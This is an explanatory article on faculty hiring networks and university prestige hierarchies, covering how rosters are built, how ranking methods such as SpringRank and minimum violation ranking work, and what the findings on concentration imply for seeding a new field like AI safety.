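# Faculty hiring networks and the prestige hierarchy of universities: how to measure them and what they imply for starting a research field

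## What a faculty hiring network shows

A faculty hiring network is a map of universities in which each arrow represents one professor and runs from the university that granted their doctorate to the one that employs them. Sociologists drew the early maps from printed staff directories, and a recent one uses records of nearly 300,000 professors at American universities. Researchers use these maps to rank departments, to study who gets academic jobs, and to follow ideas as graduates carry them between universities.

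*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that about a fifth of US universities had trained 80% of the country's professors with American doctorates. It also found that only 5–23% of professors, depending on the field, worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them.

### From a career to an arrow

The doctorate is the research degree that universities expect their professors to have. A student spends several years on original research under one professor, the advisor, and finishes with a dissertation and usually a few publications. Wapman and colleagues found that 92.7% of the professors they counted held a doctorate. Most of the fields with a much lower share are in the arts. In theatre, 67% of professors had no doctorate, so a hiring network describes theatre departments poorly.

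Some graduates enter the tenure track in the United States or Canada. They start as assistant professors on a trial period, commonly about six years, after which the university either ends the appointment or grants tenure, which normally lasts until the professor leaves or retires. Hiring studies usually count only tenured and tenure-track professors at universities that award doctorates, which leaves out lecturers on short contracts, researchers in companies and teachers at small colleges. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018), which uses a hiring network of 205 computer science departments, also leaves out professors whose doctorates came from universities outside this group.

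A job offer is partly a judgment of the university the candidate came from. A department that hires an assistant professor is filling a post for what may be thirty years with somebody who has a thin record. Its members read the candidate's papers and attend a talk, but they also rely on what they know of the advisor and the doctoral department. Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021), in *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks*, therefore treat each hire as an implicit endorsement of the doctoral university. Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair (2026), in *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem*, make the stronger claim that the hiring institution "effectively bestows prestige" on the doctoral university.

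This is a reasonable way to interpret thousands of hires but a poor way to interpret a single one, because a department may simply need somebody to teach statistics. A missing arrow is even harder to interpret, since hiring data don't show why two departments have never hired each other's graduates. Del Castillo, Meyers and Chen (2018), in *A Social Network Analysis of the ORIE Faculty Hiring Network*, list several possible reasons: one department may defer to the other, both may be equally prestigious but have few posts to fill, or one may be too new to have had the chance.

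The economist Richard Caves joined the staff of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1957 and completed a Harvard doctorate in 1958. A map of hiring among economics departments in 1960 would have shown him as one arrow from Harvard to Berkeley. In July 1962 Harvard brought him back as a full professor. From then on, his arrow would start and end at Harvard, forming a loop that marks a self-hire, a professor who works at the university that granted their doctorate. The map would no longer show his five years at Berkeley, where he had been vice-chairman of the department.

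Real datasets lose the same information. Akbari and colleagues used a list of 1,179 professors of industrial engineering and operations research that Del Castillo and colleagues had compiled in 2016. They had to ignore any job between the doctorate and the current post because the list did not include it. Only 47.5% of the self-hires in that list had gone straight from student to professor at the same university. The rest, like Caves, had worked elsewhere and come back.

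Later moves also differ in direction from first jobs. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 American professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. They used the moves themselves to rank universities, sorted them into five tiers, and found that 35.2% of moves went up at least one tier while 20.0% went down. A map of current employers mixes these later moves with first appointments, so it should make the job market look somewhat better for new graduates than it is. *US faculty — hiring flows* (Wapman and Larremore, 2022) is an interactive map of this kind, where readers can follow professors from their doctoral university to their jobs.

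### Concentration, steepness and quality

People who cite these studies often run together two measurements, and then add a conclusion that neither supports.

Concentration is the extent to which a few universities train most professors. Researchers measure it by counting each university's faculty production, the number of its doctoral graduates who hold posts in the network, and calculating how unequal the counts are. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which doesn't depend on any ranking of universities. It is 0 when every university produces the same number of professors and close to 1 when a single university produces them all.

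Measuring the steepness of the hierarchy requires a ranking. In this literature, a university's prestige is its position in a ranking that researchers infer from the hires themselves. The definition is deliberately circular, since a department ranks high when other high-ranking departments hire its graduates. An algorithm resolves the circularity by searching for the ranking that best fits all the hires at once. An upward hire is a professor who works at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. The hierarchy is steeper when a smaller share of hires are upward.

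Lee and colleagues point out that a network can have a steep hierarchy but low concentration, or the reverse. Two invented examples illustrate this. Suppose that five universities employ ten professors each. University A trains its own staff and B's, B trains C's, C trains D's, and D trains E's. Nobody has moved up, so the hierarchy is as steep as it can be, but the training is spread fairly widely, because A has produced twenty professors and B, C and D ten each. Now suppose that two giant universities employ fifty professors each and eight tiny ones employ one each. Each giant fills all its posts with the other's graduates, and the tiny universities also hire from the giants. Training is extremely concentrated, since two of the ten universities have trained all 108 professors. But whichever giant ranks first, 50 of the 108 professors, or 46%, have moved up, so the hierarchy is nearly flat.

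Concentration and steepness tend to go together, partly because departments within a field do not differ much in size. If a handful of universities train most of the professors, they cannot employ them all, and the rest have to take jobs at lower-ranked universities. Some steepness therefore follows from concentration alone. To see how much, Wapman and colleagues used a null model. They rewired the network at random, keeping each university's total of graduates placed and professors hired, and then ranked the universities again. In most fields the real hierarchy was steeper than the random ones, so concentration does not explain all of the steepness.

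Neither number measures quality, because an arrow records a hiring decision but not the reason for it. Committees might favour Harvard graduates because those graduates do better research or because the name reassures them, and the network would look the same in either case. Yan and Ni therefore describe their prestige scores as a feature of the network's structure, not as an independent measure of how good a university is. *Quantifying and Documenting Inequity in PhD-granting Mathematical Sciences Departments* (2023) uses the term "Wapman-prestige" for influence over hiring, which distinguishes it from prestige in the everyday sense.

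The same caution applies to critics of the system, as Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*. Wapman and colleagues also warn against using their results to predict individual hiring decisions, because outcomes vary a great deal among graduates of the same university.

### Where the idea came from

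The view of academic hiring as a trade in prestige goes back to the American sociologists Theodore Caplow and Reece McGee. *The Academic Marketplace* (1958, reissued by Anchor Books in 1965) uses interviews inside the hiring universities to follow a vacancy. It covers how the post falls empty and how the department judges performance, recruits, and picks the replacement. In a later introduction, which Routledge advertises with its 2017 edition, Caplow and McGee wrote that the essential commodity in this market was still prestige, which ranks universities, departments, journals and finally candidates.

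A reviewer complained in The Harvard Crimson in 1959 (*Universities on the Make Emphasize Production*) that Caplow and McGee had not spoken to anyone who was looking for a job, and that their book gave an unjustified impression of academic life as a perpetual struggle for prestige. The complaint is partly fair. Interviews of this kind are good evidence of how departments explain their choices, but they do not show where a whole discipline's graduates ended up.

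In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the Columbia sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists receive too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for work of similar merit. This is one reason a lead in prestige might last. He named the effect after a verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have much receive more. His main evidence was long interviews with Nobel laureates that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted in the early 1960s. One physicist told her that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous people". Merton found such testimony persuasive because it came from the people who benefited. He later conceded that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's material that she should have been listed as a coauthor.

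The broader process is cumulative advantage, in which an early lead, whatever its source, brings resources that lead to further success, and the gap widens until something counteracts it. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton described how this might work among universities as well as among people. In 1981 ten universities received about 28% of federal money for academic research. In 1983 two thirds of the 500 students with National Science Foundation fellowships chose just fifteen universities. Zuckerman had found that 49% of future American laureates working in universities did their prize-winning research at five universities, which together employed less than 3% of the country's academic staff.

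These figures are snapshots, and could reflect either accumulating advantage or some universities simply being better every year. Zuckerman also found that the same elite universities kept 70% of the future laureates they had trained, against 28% of their other doctoral graduates. The universities may have spotted talent early, or the people they kept may have won prizes because they worked in the best laboratories. Merton thought the theory had to explain why inequality was not far greater. If advantage only accumulated, Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller should have had nearly all the American laureates, but they had about a third.

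Sociologists made early attempts to draw a hiring network for their own discipline, where printed directories listed who worked where and who had trained them. Neither Merton nor Caplow and McGee drew one. Bair and Thompson (1985), in *The Academic Elite in Sociology*, studied the staff of eleven top-ranked sociology departments and found close ties among the departments, which hired one another's graduates and so raised one another's reputations.

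Val Burris turned that observation into a theory in a 2004 article, "The Academic Caste System". He proposed that a department's prestige depends mainly on its position in the exchange of graduates, whereas the conventional view attributed it to the research of the department's members. He mapped hiring among American sociology departments and compared each department's place in the network with its reputation among academics. According to *Academic Job Markets and Status Hierarchies* (Healy 2004), centrality in the network accounted for 84% of the variation in prestige, and Burris cited similar results for history and political science.

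Burris uses the word "caste" because prestigious departments mostly hire each other's graduates, much as high castes marry among themselves. In Burris's account, a department can rise only by placing its own graduates in those departments. The psychologist Christopher Green, summarising the article for colleagues, quoted its main evidence, that graduates of the top 20 sociology departments held 91% of the posts in those departments.

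The rewired networks show why that figure needs care. In most fields a small share of universities trains most of the professors. If the top 20 departments did so in sociology, their graduates would fill a large share of elite posts even if committees chose candidates at random. The 84% is only a correlation, and a high reputation may help a department place its graduates just as placing them helps its reputation. Headworth and Freese (2015), in *Credential Privilege or Cumulative Advantage?*, later tested the caste metaphor against Merton's process and found that a student's doctoral programme predicted publications and awards about as well as it predicted jobs.

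The change of viewpoint survives these objections. Caplow and McGee had written about a market with buyers and sellers. Healy, himself a sociologist, concluded from Burris's work that graduates looking for jobs are the currency that departments exchange, and hardly market actors themselves.

### The first teachers of a new field

Professors train students, some of whom become professors, so where a new subject finds its first professors affects how many it will have a generation later. In Wapman and colleagues' data, the typical professor works at a university 18% further down the hierarchy than the one that trained them, and universities further down place fewer graduates. The researchers combine these findings to estimate that a typical American-trained professor will supervise 2.4 times fewer future professors than their own advisor did, or five if the advisor trained twelve. A subject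 whose founders all work at universities that seldom place graduates could have excellent research groups but almost no second generation of professors.

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes making those systems act as people intend and checking that they do.

Because nobody yet holds a doctorate in a new field, its first teachers must have trained in something else, and they have to work in departments that other universities will hire from. Aaron Clauset, one of the computer scientists who mapped these networks, has argued that the prestige hierarchy can hinder the formation of new fields because ideas from less prestigious universities have to spread upward; the Santa Fe Institute reported the argument in 2015. A decade earlier, Healy had noticed a related problem. Research on social networks suggests that new ideas often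 come from people who connect separate groups, and a hiring system that prefers its own inner circle may pass over those people. Anyone deciding where to start a field therefore needs to know which departments have someone who can teach the subject, and which of those can place the students who learn it in faculty jobs.

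## Building the network and ranking the universities

Before building the network, a researcher has to decide who counts as a professor and on what date, whether to compare departments or whole universities, and which field each person belongs to. These decisions can change the results as much as the choice of ranking method, which gets more attention.

### Collecting the names

Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore compiled the best-known rosters by hand, mainly from departments' web pages and professors' homepages. The work took thousands of hours, and they published their analysis in 2015. They covered 205 computer science departments between May 2011 and March 2012, 112 business schools later in 2012 and 144 history departments in 2013, according to *faculty_hiring* (2021), the data's entry in the online network catalogue Netzschleuder.

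*Core–periphery structure in directed networks* counts 2,400 full professors, 1,772 associate professors and 860 assistant professors, the entry rank, among the 5,032 professors in the computer science roster. Departments therefore made most of the hires in the network years before 2011, and a department that had recently improved will rank lower than it deserved at the time. Akbari and colleagues plan to give recent placements more weight for this reason.

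The roster lists 5,032 professors, but only 87% of them earned their doctorates at one of the 205 universities, which leaves 4,388 arrows for a ranking. The downloadable file has 4,988 arrows because it assigns the outside doctorates, mostly foreign, to an extra node called "All others". Unless that node is deleted, the ranking will treat about 600 graduates of many different universities as if a single institution had trained them.

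The national figures come from the largest dataset, which Wapman and colleagues obtained from the Academic Analytics Research Center under a data use agreement. It lists every tenured or tenure-track professor at 392 American universities that award doctorates, for each year from 2011 to 2020. After cleaning it, they had 295,089 professors in 10,612 departments at 368 universities, which they sorted into 107 fields. The total is larger than the number of professors employed at any one time because it includes both professors who left during the decade and those who replaced them.

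Some of the cleaning was uncontroversial, such as counting a doctorate from Keble College as one from Oxford. Other steps required judgment. The researchers dropped departments that appeared in fewer than half of the years, which removed 9.1% of departments but only 3.4% of professors, along with 24 universities, most of them seminaries. When a professor disappeared from a department and later reappeared there, the researchers assumed a gap in the records and filled it in, which affected 4.7% of professors.

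They used the most recent employer for the 6.9% of professors who changed universities during the decade. When they repeated the analysis with the first employer, the share of upward hires did not change significantly in any field. Across academia as a whole, using the most recent employer gave 0.7% more upward hires, so later moves have very little effect on this share over a ten-year window.

The researchers had no field labels for individual professors, so they counted each professor in every field their department covers. Everyone in a Department of Physics and Astronomy, for example, counts in both fields, and 23% of professors have more than one field. The researchers merged a university's departments if they were in the same field, so the seven departments of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science count as one. They analysed a field separately only if at least a quarter of universities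 had a department in it, or if it had at least 500 professors whose doctoral universities also had a department in it.

According to Netzschleuder's *faculty_hiring_us* (2022), the public version of the census has 3,284 universities in its network for all of academia, because it includes every foreign and unranked university that trained one of the professors. To recover the network that Wapman and colleagues analysed, a user has to keep only the universities labelled "ranked". Each row is a pair of universities, with the number of professors in a separate column, whereas each row of the older hand-collected file is one professor. Counting rows in the newer file would therefore give Harvard the same credit for placing one graduate at a university as for placing twenty.

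Automated collection is much cheaper than either approach. Morgan, Way and Clauset (2018), in *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field*, wrote a program that starts at a department's homepage and follows the most likely links until it finds the staff directory. The program works out the directory's layout, extracts names and titles, and discards anyone whose title is not tenure-track. They ran it on the same 205 computer science departments in 2017. It found over 99% of the tenure-track professors, and over 99% of the people it listed were tenure-track.

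In a 2018 conference talk, *Automatically assembling a census of an academic field*, the same researchers reported that the program took under a minute per department on average, compared with about eight hours by hand. A fifth of the professors it found in 2017 had not been on the 2011 roster, so rosters go out of date fairly quickly. But a staff directory mainly shows who works in a department now. The program collects names, titles, email addresses and web pages, and somebody still has to find out where each person earned their doctorate before drawing an arrow for them in the network.

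All three approaches aim for a complete list. Many older studies used samples, often of eminent scientists. Morgan and colleagues object that such samples do not represent the scientific workforce. In a hiring network, a sample of prizewinners would also omit most of the professors at less prestigious universities, whose arrows show how far down the hierarchy graduates go.

### What the data leave out

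The census records the university that granted each doctorate but not the department. Someone with a mathematics doctorate from Princeton who teaches computer science at Ohio State therefore appears as an arrow from Princeton to Ohio State in the computer science network. Princeton's rank in computer science then measures how well the whole university places people in computer science departments, which may be quite different from the strength of its own computer science department. The missing department data also inflates the number of self-hires, because a chemistry professor with a physics doctorate from the same university counts as one. Wapman and colleagues therefore treat their self-hiring rates as upper limits for departments.

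The data also omit jobs outside universities. Someone who goes straight from a doctorate to a company never appears. A professor who leaves for a company is recorded only as a departure, which the census does not distinguish from retirement, death or a post abroad. In a field where industry competes for the best graduates, a university that sends many of them to companies will look weaker than it is.

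A university's faculty production is the number of its graduates who became professors. The most common misuse of these data is to treat that number as a graduate's chance of getting a faculty job. Suppose university A has placed 12 graduates as professors and B has placed 8, so A ranks first in production. If A awarded 240 doctorates over the same period and B awarded 80, then 5% of A's graduates became professors, compared with 10% of B's. Calculating a graduate's chance requires a count of all graduates, including those who never looked for an academic job.

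### Five universities and minimum violation ranking

Suppose a small field has five universities and 25 professors, with no self-hires. Each row of the table shows where one university's graduates work.

| Doctorate from | Works at A | at B | at C | at D | at E | Total trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 4 |
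| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total hired | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 25 |

The Gini coefficient of production is the sum of the differences between every pair of universities in the last column, divided by the number of universities times the number of professors. The ten differences add up to 62, so the coefficient is 62 / (5 × 25) = 0.496. With only five universities it could not exceed 0.8, the value if one of them had trained everybody, so comparing small fields with large ones is risky. The coefficient also depends on whether the list includes universities that have trained nobody. Leaving E off the list of producers, while still counting the six professors who work there, reduces it to 0.37.

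The most direct way to rank the universities is minimum violation ranking, which finds the order with the fewest upward hires, called violations. In this field the single best order is A, B, C, D, E. Under that order, only 2 of the 25 hires (8%) are upward, one from B to A and one from C to B.

Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore used this method for their three disciplines, and Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied it to nearly 24,000 scientists at Chinese universities. A university ranks high by placing graduates at universities that send it few of their own. The penalty for a hire up the ranking does not depend on how far up it goes, so a hire from the bottom to the top counts the same as one from second place to first.

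A computer can check all 120 possible orders of five universities, but 205 universities have far too many orders to check. Researchers therefore use search procedures that may find a good order but not the best one. The method also produces only an order, so it doesn't show how far ahead of second place the first is.

Lee and colleagues define steepness as the fraction of hires that point up, but then write that a larger value means a network closer to a perfect hierarchy. This contradicts their own formula, which gives a perfect hierarchy a value of zero.

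### SpringRank

De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017) proposed SpringRank in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*. The method, which Wapman and colleagues used for the national census, gives each university a score instead of just a rank. It treats each hire as a spring connecting the two universities along a vertical line. The spring is relaxed when the doctoral university is exactly one unit above the employer. Each university's score is its height when the total energy in the springs is lowest.

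In symbols, SpringRank chooses the scores that minimise

H = ½ Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of professors at university j with doctorates from university i, sᵢ and sⱼ are the two universities' scores, and the sum runs over every pair in both directions. The 1 is the relaxed length of a spring. H is the total energy, which grows with the square of each gap's difference from 1.

Minimising H requires only one linear equation per university. Multiply the university's score by the total number of hires that connect it to others, subtract each partner's score times the number of hires they share, and set the result equal to professors trained minus professors hired. For A the equation is

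13s(A) − 5s(B) − 3s(C) − 3s(D) − 2s(E) = 12 − 1 = 11

Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can fix one score at zero. With E at 0, the scores are 1.47 for A, 1.05 for B, 0.71 for C and 0.24 for D. The order is the same as before, but we can now see that D is closer to E than to C.

The gaps between scores also predict the direction of hiring. When one of two universities, i and j, hires a professor trained at the other, De Bacco and colleagues estimate the probability that i trained the professor and j is the employer as 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(sᵢ − sⱼ))), where β measures how closely hiring follows the scores. With β = 2, the gap of 0.42 between A and B gives an 84% probability that A trained the professor. In the table, A trained the professor in four of the five hires between the two, or 80%.

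A fair way to test a ranking method is to hide some of the hires, rank the universities using the rest, and predict the direction of the hidden ones. De Bacco and colleagues, who invented SpringRank, repeatedly hid a fifth of the hires in the three hand-collected networks and compared their method with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, an older method that infers scores from pairwise contests. SpringRank predicted directions at least as accurately in every trial for computer science and in about two thirds of trials for business. On a second measure, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, it usually did worse than the older model on the business network. Although the inventors were testing their own method, the test is much better evidence than a ranking's resemblance to what people already believe about universities.

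SpringRank assumes that most hires happen between universities of similar standing. A hire across a wide gap therefore pulls the two universities together, which raises the lower one's score. Suppose a sixth university, F, joins the example, having hired one graduate of A and placed none of its own. Only one spring connects F to the network, and it can relax completely, so F settles exactly one unit below A, at 0.47. This one hire puts F above D, which has placed a graduate, and well above E, which has hired two professors from A and two from B.

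Researchers can guard against this by ranking only universities that have placed somebody. In Wapman and colleagues' networks, every ranked university has placed at least one graduate in the field and hired at least one professor from within it. But removing one university can disqualify another. In the table of five universities, the rule removes E, and then D, whose only placement was at E. That leaves A, B and C with 12 professors. The same two upward hires now make up 17% of the total instead of 8%, so the hierarchy looks less steep even though nobody has changed jobs.

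### PageRank

PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, scores each university by the share of visits it would receive in the long run from a hypothetical visitor. At each step, the visitor usually picks a random professor at the current university and moves to the university where that professor earned a doctorate. About 15% of the time, the visitor instead jumps to a university chosen at random. A university scores well if its graduates make up a large part of the staff at universities that also score well.

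This is close to the everyday idea of prestige, but the results for the example are odd.

| University | Minimum violation ranking | SpringRank | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1.47 | 0.39 |
| B | 2nd | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| C | 3rd | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| D | 4th | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| E | 5th | 0.00 | 0.03 |

B overtakes A, although A has trained more professors and has placed four at B while hiring only one from B. That hire is A's only professor in the network, so a visitor who leaves A by following a professor always arrives at B. As a result, A, the most prestigious university, passes all of its influence to B. In a large field, A would have dozens of professors from various universities, and one appointment would hardly matter.

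The table also shows a weakness that does not depend on size. A and B together receive 82% of the visits, while D and E are almost indistinguishable at 0.034 and 0.030. De Bacco and colleagues criticize PageRank and related methods for this, because they tend to give high scores to a few universities and barely distinguish the rest. This may be acceptable for identifying the leading departments, but it is a poor basis for measuring how far a typical graduate moves down the hierarchy.

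### Small fields and mutual hiring

Every pair of universities in the example has at least one hire between them, but in real fields many pairs have none. Without the single hire from D to E, either order of those two would leave two upward hires, so minimum violation ranking could not determine which ranks higher. If a program reports only one of the two orders, its user won't see the tie.

Del Castillo and colleagues found an average of 14.2 professors per department in industrial engineering and operations research, compared with 21.4 in computer science and 70.1 in business schools. Self-hires, which provide no information for ranking departments, made up 14% of hires, about twice the share in computer science. Akbari and colleagues found that only 5% of the possible links between departments existed.

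Del Castillo and colleagues dealt with this by treating the network as one noisy sample of how the field hires. They drew 1,000 new networks from the observed hires, ranked the departments in each, and averaged the results. Akbari and colleagues used the same criterion but ranked only the original network. Both rankings have the same top five departments (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Princeton and Stanford), though in a different order. Lower down, the University of Texas at Austin is sixth in the original network but sixteenth in the averaged ranking, and Montana State moves from 82nd to 59th. In a field this size, the top of a ranking may be trustworthy, but a difference of ten places in the middle should carry little weight.

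Akbari and colleagues developed their method mainly to allow ties. If two departments have hired each other's graduates, ordinary minimum violation ranking has to put one above the other and count some of the hires as violations. Their version can tie the two departments, so that hires in either direction don't count as violations. In their ranking, MIT and Stanford share third place, and Cornell and Princeton share fifth. In a separate step, they also tied neighbouring departments that had no mutual hires and whose order made no difference to the fit. As a result, ten departments share last place, which reflects the evidence more accurately than ranking them 74 to 83.

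The rule for mutual hiring is too loose, however, because it allows a tie whenever there has been at least one hire in each direction, no matter how lopsided the exchange. In the five-university example, A could tie with B even though B has hired four of A's graduates and A has hired only one of B's. B could instead tie with C. Either tie leaves one violation, while the plain order from A to E leaves two, so both ties rank above the plain order and the method gives no basis for choosing between them. Requiring the exchange to be roughly balanced would fix this.

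Akbari and colleagues also divided the departments into three tiers and compared them with the tiers that Del Castillo and colleagues had found using a statistical model. Their own division did better on several measures of how one-sided hiring is between tiers. But a ranking that minimises upward hires is bound to do well on these measures, so the comparison favours their method.

### Testing a hierarchy against chance

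A ranking algorithm will find a hierarchy in almost any network, even a random one. Suppose three departments have one hire between each pair, and a coin flip determines the direction of each hire. There are eight possible outcomes. In six of them, the departments can be ranked so that no hire is upward. In the other two, the hires form a circle, and even the best ranking has one upward hire. On average, only 8% of hires are upward under the best ranking, the same share as in the five-university example.

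Fitting a ranking to the same hires it is supposed to explain can have a large effect in real data too. Orland and Padubrin (2022), in *Is there a gender hiring gap in academic economics?*, ranked 100 institutions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland from the careers of their tenured economists. According to the minimum violation ranking, the average economist worked about 23 places below their doctoral institution. According to two published rankings, the average drop was only about two places. The published rankings measure different things and the comparison used a small dataset, so not all of the gap comes from fitting. Still, it would be unwise to quote the 23-place drop without the two-place one.

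As a baseline, Wapman and colleagues used a null model that shuffles the hires but keeps each university's totals. In the example, one of A's graduates at B might swap jobs with C's graduate at E. Every total stays the same, but now two of C's graduates work at B and the number of upward hires rises from two to three. After many such swaps, only the totals remain from the original pattern. They generated 1,000 shuffled networks for each field, ranked the universities in each network, and compared its share of upward hires with the real share.

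They left self-hires in place during the shuffling. Universities hire their own graduates far more often than chance would predict, so shuffling those professors would turn many of them into hires between universities. The shuffled networks would then contain more hires for the ranking algorithm to use than the real one, making the comparison unfair. Self-hires still count in the total when the researchers calculate the share of upward hires, which lowers the share in fields with many self-hires.

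The five-university field does not pass this test. Across all the ways of assigning its 25 graduates to its 25 jobs without a self-hire, the average number of upward hires is three, or 12%, if the order from A to E is kept. In 28% of the assignments, there are two or fewer. Finding the best order for each assignment could only increase that 28%. The observed 8% is about what one would expect when A and B have trained 20 of the 25 professors and employ only six.

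De Bacco and colleagues use a different null model. They keep the number of hires between each pair of universities and randomise only the direction of each hire. They then compare the energy in the springs, which should be lower for a real hierarchy than for a random one. The history network's energy was far below that of 10,000 randomised versions. They also tested a network of dominance among Asian elephants. Minimum violation ranking ordered the elephants with just a few violations, but the network's spring energy was no lower than chance would often produce. They concluded that the elephants' hierarchy "may well be illusory".

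The five universities do pass a test of this kind. If a coin decided the direction of each of the 25 hires, there would be at most a 0.12% chance that some order of the universities left two or fewer upward hires. So hiring in this field has a clear direction, but the hierarchy is no steeper than the unequal production of professors would make it on its own. A claim that a field has a "statistically significant hierarchy" could mean that hiring has a direction, or that the hierarchy is steeper than unequal production would explain, so readers can't evaluate it without knowing what the researchers randomised.

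### Fields without departments

All of these methods start from a list of departments, and a new field has none. Wapman and colleagues note that in their census, a university without a botany department cannot have a rank in botany. Professors who work on AI safety appear in the census only under their departments' fields, such as computer science or philosophy, so no filter on the existing data can identify them as a group.

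Researchers therefore have to build the roster one person at a time. They first set a rule for who belongs, such as a minimum number of publications on the subject within the last few years. They then search the literature for people who meet the rule, check that each holds a tenured or tenure-track post, and record each person's doctoral university, doctoral department, advisor and appointment dates. This is slow, but it fixes one defect of the census, because a CV usually names the department that granted the doctorate.

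Sullivan, Friedler and Clauset (2025) did part of this work for computer science in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*. They collected by hand a list of 5,670 professors in American departments that award doctorates and linked it to coauthorship records in DBLP, a database of computer science publications. A researcher could start from a list like this and follow coauthorship links from known AI safety papers to find others in the field. The search would be weakest outside computer science and would tend to miss people who work alone.

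The rule for including professors in the roster will largely determine the result. If one relevant paper is enough, the roster will include professors who wrote it because a student was interested and who do not plan to teach the subject. If most of a person's recent work must be on the subject, the roster may contain only a few people and exclude well-known professors who could start a group right away. The safest course is to publish the results under both a strict and a loose rule.

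Even a good roster will be too small for ranking universities. A field with fifty professors has at most fifty arrows, and the case of university F shows how much a single arrow can affect the ranking. The practical solution is to measure each university's prestige in an established field that would employ the new researchers, usually computer science, and use the new roster only to show where the people are. This assumes that a university that places its computer scientists well would place its AI safety graduates equally well, which can't be tested with hiring data until departments have hired enough of those graduates.

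## How concentrated and how steep faculty hiring is

*Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) used three hand-collected rosters and found that a quarter of the universities had trained between 71% and 86% of the professors, depending on the discipline. In an article for Slate, Clauset (2015) reported that the smallest group of universities that had trained half of the professors numbered 18 in computer science, 16 in business and 8 in history, or 9%, 14% and 6% of the departments on their respective rosters. By share of departments, history was the most concentrated of the three and business the least.

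Hiring was also steep. According to Inside Higher Ed, only 9–14% of professors worked in a higher-ranked department than the one that trained them, and the average professor worked 27 to 47 places below their doctoral department. The ten leading departments in each discipline had trained 1.6 to 3 times as many professors as the next ten and 2.3 to 5.6 times as many as the third ten. The article misreports the second range as comparing the second ten with the third, but a sentence it quotes from the paper gives the correct comparison.

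A graduate is about equally likely to move up or down only if each department trains about as many professors as it employs. In the five-university example, where two universities had trained most of the professors, assigning graduates to jobs at random produced only 12% upward hires. A share of 9–14% looks extraordinary against a baseline of 50%, but that baseline is wrong. Clauset implied it when he told Inside Higher Ed that in a meritocracy a graduate would be about equally likely to move in either direction.

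### A fifth of the universities, four fifths of the professors

Wapman and colleagues' census extended the count to every field. Of the 387 American universities it included as places of training, 79 (20.4%) had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates. Eight universities had trained a fifth of these professors, and the 308 that had trained the fewest together accounted for another fifth. On average, each of the eight had therefore trained 38 times as many professors as each of the 308.

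The five universities that had trained the most professors were Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford. Together they had trained 13.8% of American-trained professors, or about 33,000 people, slightly more than the 31,845 trained at all foreign universities combined.

These percentages leave out professors who had a foreign doctorate or no doctorate. CU Boulder's *A handful of universities may control flow of ideas, people in academia* (2022), a press release from the researchers' university, misreports the 80% as a share of all tenure-track professors. The correct figure for all professors in the census is about 65%.

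The Gini coefficient of faculty production was 0.75 for academia as a whole. The American Physical Society's magazine compared this to the distribution of wealth in the world's most unequal countries. Single fields have lower coefficients. The coefficient was 0.73 for engineering as a whole, but between 0.58 and 0.68 for the ten fields within it. Pooling the fields raises the coefficient because largely the same universities lead in all of them. A coefficient for one field therefore shouldn't be compared with the 0.75 for all of academia.

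University size does not fully explain why some universities train more professors than others. Wapman and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.76) between the number of professors a university employs and the number of its graduates who teach elsewhere, but the second number is more unequally distributed. The two distributions differed by more than chance would explain in 91 of the 107 fields, and self-hires obscured the difference in four of the other 16.

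This test measures size by the number of professors, not the number of doctorates awarded. A critic on the blog Why Evolution Is True (2022) was not surprised to read that no historically Black university was among the leading fifth, since these universities award few doctorates. The critic objected that the coverage gave no figures for doctorates awarded. The objection is sound, because the census has no such figures either.

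Some evidence from English departments, however, suggests that the number of doctorates isn't the whole explanation. Inside Higher Ed described a study that ranked programmes using U.S. News and counted graduates as well as hires. It found that 12.4% of graduates of the top six programmes got jobs at the 28 highest-ranked universities, compared with 0.21% of graduates of the bottom half of programmes. These are rates per graduate, so differences in the number of graduates cannot account for the 59-fold gap. The ranking was also not fitted to the hires.

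### How far professors move

According to CU Boulder, 12% of professors in computer science and only 6% in economics worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. Among broad areas, the hierarchy was steepest in the humanities, where 12% had moved up, and in mathematics and computing (13%), and least steep in medicine and health (21%). Some of the other 88% in computer science worked at the university that trained them, so not all of them had moved down.

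The few economists who move up typically climb only 6% of the hierarchy, or six places among 100 departments, the shortest climb in any field. In agronomy the typical climb is 26%. Falls are longer. The typical professor who moves down drops 28% of the hierarchy in electrical engineering, where falls are shortest, and 46% in classics, where they are longest. Wu (2025), a study of doctoral origins at leading universities and colleges, cites an estimate that 15 programmes trained 60% of economics professors and six trained about a third.

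In 94 of the 107 fields, the real hierarchy was significantly steeper than in Wapman and colleagues' shuffled networks, which keep the number of faculty each university produces and hires. The other 13 fields still have hierarchies, but their steepness was not significantly different from what unequal production would create. In three of these fields, pharmacy, immunology and pathology, most of the shuffled networks were steeper than the real one.

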